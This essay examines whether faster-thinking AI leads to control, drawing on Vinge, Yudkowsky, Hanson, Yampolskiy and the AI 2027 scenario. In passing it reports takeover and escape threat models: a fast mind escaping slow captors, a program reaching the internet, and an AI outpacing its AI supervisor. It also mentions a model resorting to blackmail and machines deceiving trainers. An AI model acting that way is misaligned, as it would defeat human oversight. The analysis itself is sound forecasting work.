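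For a project that is half thinking and half such experiments, a factor of 2.3 would raise the largest speedup that faster thinking can produce from 2 to 4.6. This is good evidence for the reply to Kelly, at least in a field where the experiments are computer programs. Frontier models' ratings have also doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every fourteen months before that.

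The same study gives a reason for caution. The models came to need much less computing to match the experts, but Sherburn found no acceleration in the quality of their final results. Their scores kept doubling about every 14.6 months, as they had before.

TasteVal also gives the researcher a problem, and choosing the problem is often the harder part of the job. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that skill with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had already picked the better proposal in each pair, and another researcher would agree with them an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's leading public model in August 2026, agreed 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A fast researcher who chooses problems poorly will complete many projects that aren't worth doing.

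### Mathematics, where almost everything is thinking

If bottlenecks limit fast thinkers, fast-thinking machines should have the largest effect in fields with hardly any bottlenecks. Pure mathematics is the obvious test because proofs don't require laboratory work.

The effect on mathematics has been enormous. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 long-standing problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its agents. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the average solution used about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by the company's public models. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the release resolved 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one list. In September the same model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow,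 in 88 hours. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics.

Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, a response to that proof, proposes a scale that runs from deductive fields to experimental ones. Theoretical computer science, which is also entirely deductive, is next to mathematics on this scale and has seen a similar run of results. Physics is closer to the experimental end, since only experiments can decide between two consistent theories. The article is an opinion piece whose writer admits to a limited grasp of abstract mathematics, but its ordering is what the bottleneck argument predicts, and the evidence so far fits it.

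The results in mathematics don't isolate the effect of speed, though. Mathematicians had worked on many of these problems for decades without success, and the machines found new proofs rather than doing the same thinking in less time. They also ran many attempts at once. At the effort OpenAI allowed, they failed on about nine problems in ten. With faster chips, the agents might have solved more of those problems or only reached the same failures sooner.

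Even here, human understanding became a bottleneck as soon as the proofs appeared. Many of the papers run to more than a hundred pages, and Hindustan Times expects mathematicians to need years to understand them. For 127 of the problems, OpenAI supplied code that lets a computer check the logic without waiting for a human referee, but mathematicians still need time to understand a proof well enough to build on it. Before the release, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without adding to anyone's understanding.

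So the size of the speedup depends on what counts as finishing the project. The gain was huge if the aim was a correct proof, because p was then close to 1. It was smaller if mathematicians also had to understand why the theorem is true, because the time they need to read has hardly changed. A forecaster who quotes the larger gain should say that it applies only to producing a correct proof.

### From a result to its use

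Putting a discovery to use takes still more time. OpenAI's release included a method for multiplying large grids of numbers in fewer steps than any previously known method. Such multiplications make up most of the world's computing, yet thezvi reports that nobody had found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generally expect a long delay between an invention and its effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that how quickly AI's effects arrive will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly the technology advances.

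Alexander compares the pace of AI adoption to that of the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He expects AI to spread faster. A company that bought computers in 1990 also had to find people to set them up, secure them and train everyone else, whereas a capable AI could do much of that work itself. He gives an even chance that AI able to do nine in ten office and professional jobs would be doing half of them within ten years. Regulation is his main reason for thinking adoption might take longer, though he notes that it has delayed Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

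A forecast should give more weight to Kelly's complaint about slow cells than to More's about slow colleagues, because people can't simply decide to make a cell divide faster. A government that chooses to take two years over a permit may choose to take two weeks in a war or an epidemic, and companies reorganise faster when a competitor threatens to put them out of business. Anyone estimating how much a fast machine could shorten a project should list the steps that would remain and mark the ones people could waive if they wanted the result badly enough. The list also helps in judging whether machines will end up "in charge", because some delays, such as a second signature on a payment or a vote in parliament, exist to give people time to refuse.

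## Separating outcomes that can be predicted from steps that cannot

Listing a project's bottlenecks helps an observer estimate when it will finish, but only if the observer knows what the finished project would look like. Vinge doubted that anyone could know this once minds greater than human were doing the work. The sample claim, by contrast, says that machines will end up in charge but leaves out every step on the way.

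### The opaque wall

Vinge met this difficulty when writing fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on LessWrong, quotes his account of an early attempt at a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that every writer who imagines a mind greater than their own faces the same problem. In 1993 he reported that other writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, were meeting the same "opaque wall". They had once felt free to set unknowable futures millions of years ahead, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed unknowable.

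Novelists' difficulty writing about machines that think faster than people is weak evidence that the outcome can't be predicted. A writer who can't supply the scenes, motives and dialogue a novel needs has failed to predict the steps, but might still know how the story ends.

Vinge put the wall in front of only some fast machines. He distinguished mere fast thinking from "strong superhumanity", which he said would be "more than cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind", and he expected the best guesses about the future to come from thinking about the strong kind. Hanson, summarising the essay in 1998, took this to mean that people might well understand a future of sped-up human minds. Vinge himself made a prediction about such a mind. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and he had little doubt that the prisoner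 would find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's time. Three such years would last about a minute and a half for the masters. This is an outcome prediction, because Vinge was confident of the escape without knowing the method. Since the sample claim mentions only speed, citing Vinge's wall is not enough to dismiss it.

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea. Thirteen sent comments and Vinge replied, as Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Anyone could then join two weeks of debate on the Extropians mailing list. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight of the comments under the same title, including Max More's about money and slow colleagues.

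Bostrom complained that people used "singularity" for at least three separate ideas: extremely fast progress, superintelligence and unpredictability. The first two could happen without the third. He considered unpredictability a very strong claim, because it means that nobody can learn anything about the later world, however hard they try. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, since nothing they did would have a foreseeable effect.

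Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if many independent agents competed, economics would describe some of their behaviour. He also argued that since people will build the machines, the builders' values may decide what the world becomes. A forecaster could then list the values that influential people are likely to hold and derive a final state of the world from each. Bostrom acknowledged that this might be hard. Even knowing that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible, a forecaster might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would produce it. He also acknowledged that a serious mistake could give the machine values nobody intended, a possibility that matters much more in later arguments.

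Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison of people facing posthuman minds with goldfish facing people. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they can't handle abstract ideas at all. Since people can handle such ideas, they can learn a good deal about minds more capable than their own, and groups of people already manage systems too complicated for any one member. Hanson thought the view ahead "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall.

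The physicist Michael Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody can make useful predictions about a world that machines dominate. He argued that predicting an event doesn't require certainty, only a reason to consider some futures more probable than others. Before the American election of 1996, nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability that he would. At the very least, people can rule some things out. Even a superintelligence probably can't send a signal faster than light, because relativity implies that such a signal could carry a message into the past. In 1982 physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. Nielsen also hoped that computer scientists would prove more about which problems no computer can solve efficiently, since those limits would apply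 to any machine.

Vinge conceded most of what was in dispute. On 7 September, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, told the mailing list that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally. Vinge's own summary (1998), also headed *Singularity*, reached the list nine days later. In it, he wrote that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that he liked speculating about the posthuman world. The remaining claim is about degree, and Hanson said it was hard to object to much.

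### Knowing the end without the route

Yudkowsky agrees with Vinge that we can't predict the steps such machines will take, but he thinks we can still predict the outcome. In his airport example, a passenger who doesn't know the city can't predict any of the driver's turns but still expects to reach the airport. The passenger would expect to get there even if the driver lived across town and took completely different roads.

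*Belief in Intelligence* also takes up a puzzle about chess. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster, whom he names Mr. G. To guess the next move of either player, he could only pick the move that looked best to him, so he would make the same guess for both. Yet he believes that Kasparov is the better player, and he wonders what that belief amounts to. His answer is that it is a prediction about the final position, which will probably be one of the vast number in which Kasparov has won. The stronger he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on that set of positions. (With ratings for both players, the Elo formula would give him a number.)

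An outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. Suppose a driver heading to the airport might take any of a thousand routes, all equally likely. If 990 of them end at the airport and the other ten end in a breakdown or a traffic jam, the driver has a 99% chance of arriving, but any guess at the route has only a 0.1% chance of being right.

probability of any one route = 1 / 1,000 = 0.1%

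probability of arriving = 990 / 1,000 = 99%

If a driver picks at random from a thousand routes, 99% of which reach the destination, a passenger can be nearly certain of arriving but has little chance of guessing the route. Doubling the number of routes halves the chance of guessing the right one, but the chance of arriving stays the same if 99% of them still reach the destination. So being unable to guess a mind's next step is not, by itself, evidence against a prediction of where it will end up.

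The passenger can be 99% confident of reaching the airport because they know something about the driver, and counting routes can't replace that knowledge. A driver who tossed a coin at each of ten junctions would also have about a thousand possible routes (2^10 = 1,024), but if only ten of those led to the airport, the chance of arriving would be about 1%.

One commenter on the essay objected that a pinball's path is also hard to calculate, yet everybody knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that we can predict this without assuming the ball has a goal, because the chances of it bouncing left or right at each point are enough to work out where it will finish, whereas knowing the chances of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to work out how the game will end.

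*Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary program, RandomBlue, to explain why you can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Before each move by the chess computer Deep Blue, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue plays by drawing a move at random according to those probabilities. On any given turn, you therefore give the same probabilities to both machines' moves. But you expect Deep Blue to beat you, while RandomBlue will sooner or later draw one of the blunders that you couldn't rule out. A strange move from RandomBlue is probably a mistake, whereas one from Deep Blue probably means that it has found something you missed, so you should become more confident that you are losing. With unlimited time to calculate, you could work out the result from the moves alone, but otherwise you have to rely on knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win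 and is good at it.

Another commenter pointed out that none of this requires a clever machine. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C knows roughly how warm the room will be tomorrow but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people visit. The temperature prediction is reliable only if you know the setting, the heater is powerful enough for a very cold night, and nobody is running an equally powerful air conditioner in the same room, set to 15°C. Similarly, to predict what a mind will bring about, you need to know its goal, and it must be able to reach that goal and have no opponent of about the same strength. Deep Blue's makers knew its goal, but Kasparov was close to its equal. It lost their match in 1996 and won the rematch a year later.

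### Whether fast machines meet the conditions

We can't infer a machine's goals from its speed. Programmers choose a chess engine's goal, but a language model acquires whatever goals it has through training. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the preferences of a mature AI will be "practically impossible to predict". This seems to rule out predicting outcomes the way a passenger predicts that a driver will reach the airport, since the passenger has to know where the driver wants to go.

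The usual way around the problem is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of an explorer who finds superconducting cables in a giant alien machine. The explorer could infer that the machine's makers wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Likewise, a capable AI with almost any goal would have a use for energy, materials and freedom from interference.

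The same arithmetic applies to goals as to routes. If 990 of 1,000 equally likely goals would leave no room for people, that outcome is 99% likely even though nobody knows which goal the AI has. But passengers have seen many drivers reach airports, while nobody has counted the goals an AI might have.

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think the goals are more predictable than this. They argue that training directly adjusts all the connections in a network, much as learning adjusts a brain, so a machine's values should follow its training fairly closely. In the same way, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too. A commenter on their essay replied that developers have this fine control only in principle, because in practice they adjust the connections by a simple rule, towards targets they choose largely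 by intuition. If Barnett and colleagues are right, forecasters can know a machine's goals fairly well and should expect them to be mostly the intended ones. Otherwise, the forecast depends on what share of possible goals is dangerous, which nobody has measured.

Faster machines aren't necessarily more able. The small chess network ran nearly three times as fast as a larger one and still lost. Confidence in Kasparov also comes from his record against other masters. Fast machines have a record in drafting documents and proving theorems, but none in governing a country. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) notes that a novice playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. He cautions that every computer is part of the real world, and a clever enough program might get onto the internet and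 pay a bystander to punch the other player.

The condition about opponents is the hardest for the sample claim to meet. Companies sell fast machines to anyone who can pay, including governments and each other, whereas "whoever thinks faster" suggests a single fast machine among slow opponents. In the London trading races, an observer could be nearly certain that a fast firm would beat the slow ones without knowing which of the six leading firms would win the next race. Similarly, if a country's ministries, banks and army all use equally fast machines, an observer can predict that the machines will do much of the work, but can't tell from their speed who gives them orders.

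### A proof about smarter minds

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has gone further than Vinge and tried to prove that people can't predict what a superior mind will do. Yampolskiy (2019) argues by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI*. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can make such predictions.

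Yampolskiy claims that nobody can predict a superintelligence's actions "precisely and consistently". Chess makes this plausible, since anyone who always knew Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. But the claim only rules out predicting every decision, so somebody might still get 99% of them right. Some decisions are easy to predict, such as a superintelligence's moves in noughts and crosses.

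Yampolskiy writes that his result doesn't rule out statistical predictions that do better than chance, and he agrees that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. He cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. For some of these grids, the only way to find out what every cell will do is to run the whole process. Yet Israeli and Goldenfeld found that a coarser description, which ignores the details, can make the large-scale behaviour predictable. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody will ever make AI completely safe, but that people can make it safer because they can predict some of what it will do.

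The proof also depends on what counts as being smart. Suppose a machine thinks exactly as a capable person does, only ten thousand times faster. Given the same information and enough time, a person could go through the same reasoning and reach the same decisions. One minute of the machine's thought would take the person about 167 hours, or a little over four working weeks. One hour would take five years, at 2,000 working hours a year. If being smart includes being fast, the proof shows only that the person can't predict the machine in time, not that the person could never follow its reasoning. An auditor could still pick one minute of the machine's reasoning and check it in about a month.

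Vinge's exemption for sped-up human minds is safer to rely on in their first weeks than in their later years. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century. They would understand a plan to cool a house with river water, but they couldn't tell that the air conditioner would work, because they didn't know the necessary physics. The people who eventually discovered that physics had much the same brains and about nine hundred more years. At ten thousand times human speed, a machine gets through nine hundred years of thinking in 33 days. Bottlenecks such as experiments, which produced much of the physics, would slow it down. But a mind that was merely fast could still gather knowledge until its plans made no more sense to people than the sketch would have made in the eleventh century.

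### Discoveries that nobody can forecast

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more general reason to doubt forecasts that depend on new knowledge. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. The second premise is hard to deny, because anyone who could state a theorem of 2030 today, with good reason to believe it, would already have discovered it. Popper thought this applied to calculating machines as much as to scientists, since neither can predict its own future results.

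He didn't think this ruled out all prediction. An economist can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The argument applies only as far as new knowledge affects the result, but that covers much of what people say about fast machines. One of the main reasons to care about their speed is that they might discover things sooner.

Matrix multiplication, the multiplying of grids of numbers, provided an example in November 2026. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n grids takes about n³ arithmetic operations. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced it to about 2.371. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the answer contains n² numbers. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic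 Goal* (2021) presented this as the goal of the field, and described opinions about it as coming down to "a sense of how the world should be".

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that brought the exponent for matrix multiplication down to 9/4 (2.25). On 24 November it released a proof, also by one of its models, that the exponent can't go any lower, although anyone extending the trend would have expected more progress towards 2. The Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) gives the exact bound from OpenAI's proof. Any method for multiplying two n by n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. For 10,000 by 10,000 matrices, that is 500 million, or five times as many as there are numbers in the answer, and the ratio rises as the matrices get bigger.

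According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the prospect of proving any exponent above 2 surprised the computer scientist Scott Aaronson more than the figure of 2.25 did. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the exponent is 2. A computer has checked OpenAI's lower bound for methods that never divide, but that check doesn't cover the full proof, which also allows division.

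The steps were just as hard to foresee. The proof goes through a problem that looks unrelated, checking whether a list contains the same item twice. If anyone could multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4, they could use the method to check many lists with less work than the task is known to need. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, then noticed a further result that OpenAI hadn't announced. By their analysis, an intermediate step shows that the number of logic gates a circuit needs to detect a repeated item grows faster than the list does. Researchers had been stuck on results of this kind since the early 1970s. Zamir couldn't tell whether anyone at OpenAI had realised that the proof contained this one.

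Yudkowsky's method could have predicted part of this. An observer who had seen the October results, and knew that the model was trying to settle the exponent, might reasonably have expected it to succeed. But the observer couldn't have worked out the figure of 9/4 from the model's goal, because the model didn't choose the answer the way a driver chooses a destination. When an outcome depends on what a mind discovers, knowing its goal and ability can at best show that it will probably discover something. Many forecasts about fast machines overlook this. "AI will soon cure most cancers", for instance, assumes that the machines will have the goal of finding cures and that there are cures they could find soon, but nobody knows yet whether such cures exist.

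The result also provides the kind of limit that Nielsen hoped for in 1998. The case that a computer has checked covers methods that may add, subtract and multiply exactly but never divide. No future machine, however fast or clever, will get the exponent below 9/4 with such a method. Hardly anyone expected this discovery, but it allows a prediction about superintelligence that is much safer than any about who will be in charge.

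### Testing a prediction that leaves out the steps

If a prediction covers only the final outcome, people may not be able to test it until that outcome arrives. Barnett and colleagues raise this objection against Yudkowsky and Soares, who predict that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues call a theory about training AI "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences and none that anyone can test on earlier systems. They agree that demanding a hostile superintelligence as evidence would be unreasonable, but they want predictions about the kinds of machine people already use. By their account, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and have explained each new piece of evidence as compatible with their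 theory all along.

In the online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares cite present-day behaviour as signs that AIs have alien drives, including a model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are all too human. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but as one commenter on their essay pointed out, a machine doesn't have to be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

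Yudkowsky answered earlier complaints of this kind by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. The airport example partly supports him, since a passenger who can't predict the turns may still be right about the arrival. But the passenger's prediction has a deadline, and other people have tested similar predictions on many earlier journeys. Yudkowsky describes his prediction about Kasparov as "testable, falsifiable", and anyone can test it by watching the game. The prediction of extinction has no date, so waiting can't refute it. It is falsifiable in principle, because it would be wrong if people built a superintelligence in the way Yudkowsky and Soares describe and then survived. But nobody could run that test safely, and nobody would survive to record the result if the prediction were right.

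Some commenters defended reasoning without data. One argued that if a person can already work out how a machine might deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry about future machines, even if present ones aren't capable of it. This is a good argument for taking precautions but a much weaker one for near-certainty, because a long chain of reasoning about machines that don't exist can go wrong in places nobody can check.

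Defenders also reply that the objection applies to both sides. If an optimist and a pessimist expect the same events until superintelligence arrives, no earlier event can favour either theory, so the optimist's is as hard to test as the pessimist's. However, Barnett and colleagues make a prediction that people will be able to check before then. They expect machines to pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some situations but not others, as a company like Microsoft can, and they expect developers to find and fix problems along the way.

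Researchers could test Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction in the same period, because the reasons behind it also apply to weaker machines. If training produces goals that nobody can predict, researchers should find current systems pursuing aims that their developers never intended. If machines are getting better at reaching their goals, then when somebody blocks one way to a goal, they should find another more often. Researchers can look for both without predicting a machine's next move.

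The sample claim, "whoever thinks faster ends up in charge", is much easier to test than the prediction of extinction because it applies to people and machines that already exist. So far it has fit the evidence badly. GPT-4o was faster than GPT-5 at office work but less useful, and the fastest trading firms still follow rules that exchanges and regulators write. Both cases count against the claim as a general rule, though neither shows what would happen at ten thousand times human speed.

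## Choosing between a specific forecast, a probability and a scenario

Suppose a forecaster is fairly sure that fast machines will take over much of a bank's paperwork. She can make a specific forecast with a date and a test, estimate the probability, or write a scenario that follows one bank over two years. A manager deciding whether to renew an office lease wants the date, and an insurer pricing the bank's policy wants the probability. The scenario is most useful to the staff who would have to cope if the machines stopped working.

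### Specific forecasts and The Age of Em

A specific forecast suits people who have to commit to a plan. It is also the easiest form to learn from, because it can clearly turn out wrong. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) complains that people with confident opinions about AI usually word them so that nothing could refute them. A prediction that an AI system will pass Berkeley's PhD qualifying exam by a given date can be proved wrong, unlike the claim that "AIs will be as smart as PhDs".

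The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with roughly ten forecasts for the next twelve months, and the following edition includes grades for them. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. Readers can't judge the 48% hit rate without knowing how hard the forecasts were, since anyone could score 100% by making only safe predictions, such as that chips will get faster. Without a probability for each forecast, they also can't tell which of the 23 failures the writers had considered nearly certain to come true and which they had considered unlikely.

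Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is probably the most detailed set of forecasts about fast minds. An "em", or brain emulation, is a computer model built from a scan of a person's brain cells and their connections, and it behaves as that person would. Hanson guesses that a typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a person, then uses ordinary economics and physics to work out how ems would live.

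Robin Hanson starts with wages. A company that has one em (an emulated human brain) who is a good lawyer can make a second for the price of the hardware. Employers keep making copies until an em lawyer earns barely more than it costs to run, so wages fall close to subsistence.

People start to notice a delay in conversation at around a tenth of a second. For a mind a thousand times faster, that is a tenth of a millisecond, enough time for light to reach a point 15 kilometres away and return. A reply from the far side of the Earth would seem to take more than two minutes. So ems who work together would crowd into a few very dense cities.

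Hanson derives a robot body size for fast minds. The time a limb takes to move back and forth is roughly proportional to its length, so a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would feel at home in a body a thousand times shorter, or under two millimetres tall.

Hanson acknowledges that all this depends on emulation arriving before any other kind of AI that can do most human jobs. Many critics thought ordinary AI would come first. Hanson replied that it was progressing too slowly. He had asked experts how far their own branch of AI had come in the previous twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that pace, going from the start to human ability would take two to four centuries.

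The critics were right about this. Ten years after the book appeared, language models draft contracts and prove theorems, but nobody has emulated a human brain.

Other critics accepted the condition but disputed what follows from it. Scott Alexander thought Hanson's ems stayed too human, since competition would push their owners to edit them into something much stranger. Hanson answers that brains are too tangled to redesign quickly, and he expects the whole era to last only one or two calendar years. The economist Bryan Caplan thought people would keep ems as docile slaves. Hanson replied that where free workers already earn little more than their running costs, an owner gains little by enslaving them.

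When the condition of a forecast fails, nobody can test the rest, so a reader has to check which parts depended on it. The wage argument requires only workers that an employer can copy cheaply, and language models meet that requirement. The argument about cities applies to any two very fast machines that need to communicate without delay. The claim that an em would stay recognisably human, with a human's friendships and need for rest, depends entirely on copying a brain. Hanson allowed for some of this, expecting his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his assumptions held, and in far fewer if they didn't.

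### The story in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month account of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research. The writers published it in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Eli Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wrote it because they knew of no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

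In the story, thinking speed starts to matter in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a system called Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed. Yet the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments still take time and extra programming helps less and less. Amdahl's formula gives about the same result if a 30-fold speedup applies to 78% of the research time.

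In the scenario, progress reaches ten times the human rate by June. Researchers go to bed and wake up to another week's worth of results, and people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in a day. In September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a better system, Agent-4, that think roughly 50 times faster than people, so "a year passes every week" inside the company. Agent-3, which is supposed to supervise Agent-4, can no longer follow it. Artificial superintelligence, much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December. The story has two endings, and in the darker one the machines replace humanity.

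The speedups in the story are much smaller than the sample claim's ten-thousand-fold speedup. At the story's estimate of ten words a second for human thinking, a 30-fold speedup is about 300 words a second. OpenAI's fastest service for GPT-5.6 Sol reached that speed in August 2026, seven months earlier than in the story, though nobody outside the company knows how many copies it could run at that rate.

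The September figures are harder to accept. In them, thinking and progress both run 50 times faster, even though the company is badly short of computing power for its experiments. By Amdahl's formula, faster thinking alone could speed up progress 50 times only if the project consisted entirely of thinking. The rest of the gain has to come from the number of copies and from their choosing much better experiments. The TasteVal study estimated the gain from better choices of experiment at a factor of 2.3 for a 2026 model.

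Readers have disagreed about what kind of prediction *AI 2027* is, partly because its writers describe it in two ways. They call it a scenario and compare it to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which are not read as forecasts, but they also call it their best guess and give their goal as "predictive accuracy". The title also leaves out their uncertainty about timing. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI when they published, and that the dates by which they gave even odds were somewhat later. They also thought the events of 2027 might go up to about five times faster or slower than they had written.

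### Errors in the timelines model

The story draws on several research supplements, including a computer model of when a "superhuman coder" might arrive. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code and found serious problems, described in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

The model follows the "time horizon" of AI systems, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that they complete 80% of the time. It starts at 15 minutes in 2025. In one version, to which the forecasters gave about 40% of the weight, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

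4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + 3.28 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

This is the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's speed explosion. The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value, even if systems in 2025 could do only a nanosecond's work. One Reddit user tried something similar, changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

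titotal accepts that a curve which eventually breaks can be a fair approximation for a short stretch. He wanted evidence for choosing this one, and found very little. To make the point he drew six curves that arguably fit the same data. One reached the target by mid-2026. A plain extension of the long-run trend got there in 2031 or 2035, depending on where one put the target, and a curve that levelled off never got there at all.

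The reply, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, admits "a few outright errors". Fixing these and the other weaknesses that titotal and another critic found moved the middle estimate of one model, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The reply also argues that without models people would have only intuition, and that intuition plus a model is better. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another blogger admired titotal's detective work but thought titotal was much surer of his philosophical conclusions than of his technical ones.

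titotal has the better of the argument about this particular curve, because a calculation that hardly responds to its starting point can't do much to discipline anyone's intuition. His objection does less damage to the story, which is useful even to someone who would put every event in it five years later.

### How the story has held up

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have graded their own predictions twice. They wait, check whether events are roughly following the scenario, estimate how fast they are moving compared with it, and adjust their expectations to match. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the first results, and the last row of this table comes from the second grading, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

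| Subject | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI projects | under way by mid-2026 | no sign by August 2026 |

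The first grading put progress on measurable things at about 65% of the story's pace and rated most of the descriptive predictions as on schedule. The second, in August 2026, put the pace at 70 to 90%. The largest error was about how much attention the public would give AI.

That is a respectable record, especially compared with that of critics who expected the agents of 2025 to remain demonstrations for years. But the percentages depend on which predictions are counted and how they are weighted. Seven of the 15 predictions in the first grading were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75%, while averaging by category gives 65%, which AI Futures Project preferred because computing was less central to the question. The second grading also dropped some old predictions, including those about mid-2025 test scores, which had gone badly. So the rise from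 65% to between 70% and 90% doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress sped up.

The predictions in AI 2027 that have been graded so far were also the easier ones to make. The trends of early 2025 were already known when it described the middle of that year, and AI 2027 says that its account up to the end of 2026 is better grounded than what follows. Nothing in the record yet bears on whether a machine like Agent-4 would have goals of its own, which decides how the story ends.

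In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a story about the years through 2026. He anticipated models that reason in writing before they answer, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests that someone who didn't know the story's date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". The story is good evidence that a detailed scenario can be informative, but people went back to it because it had turned out well, and they rarely go back to scenarios that didn't.

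### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true as told. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the whole has a 35% chance:

0.9 × 0.9 × … (ten times) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Detail makes a forecast seem more probable to most readers, though. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported experiments on what they called the conjunction fallacy. In the most famous one, students read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They were asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

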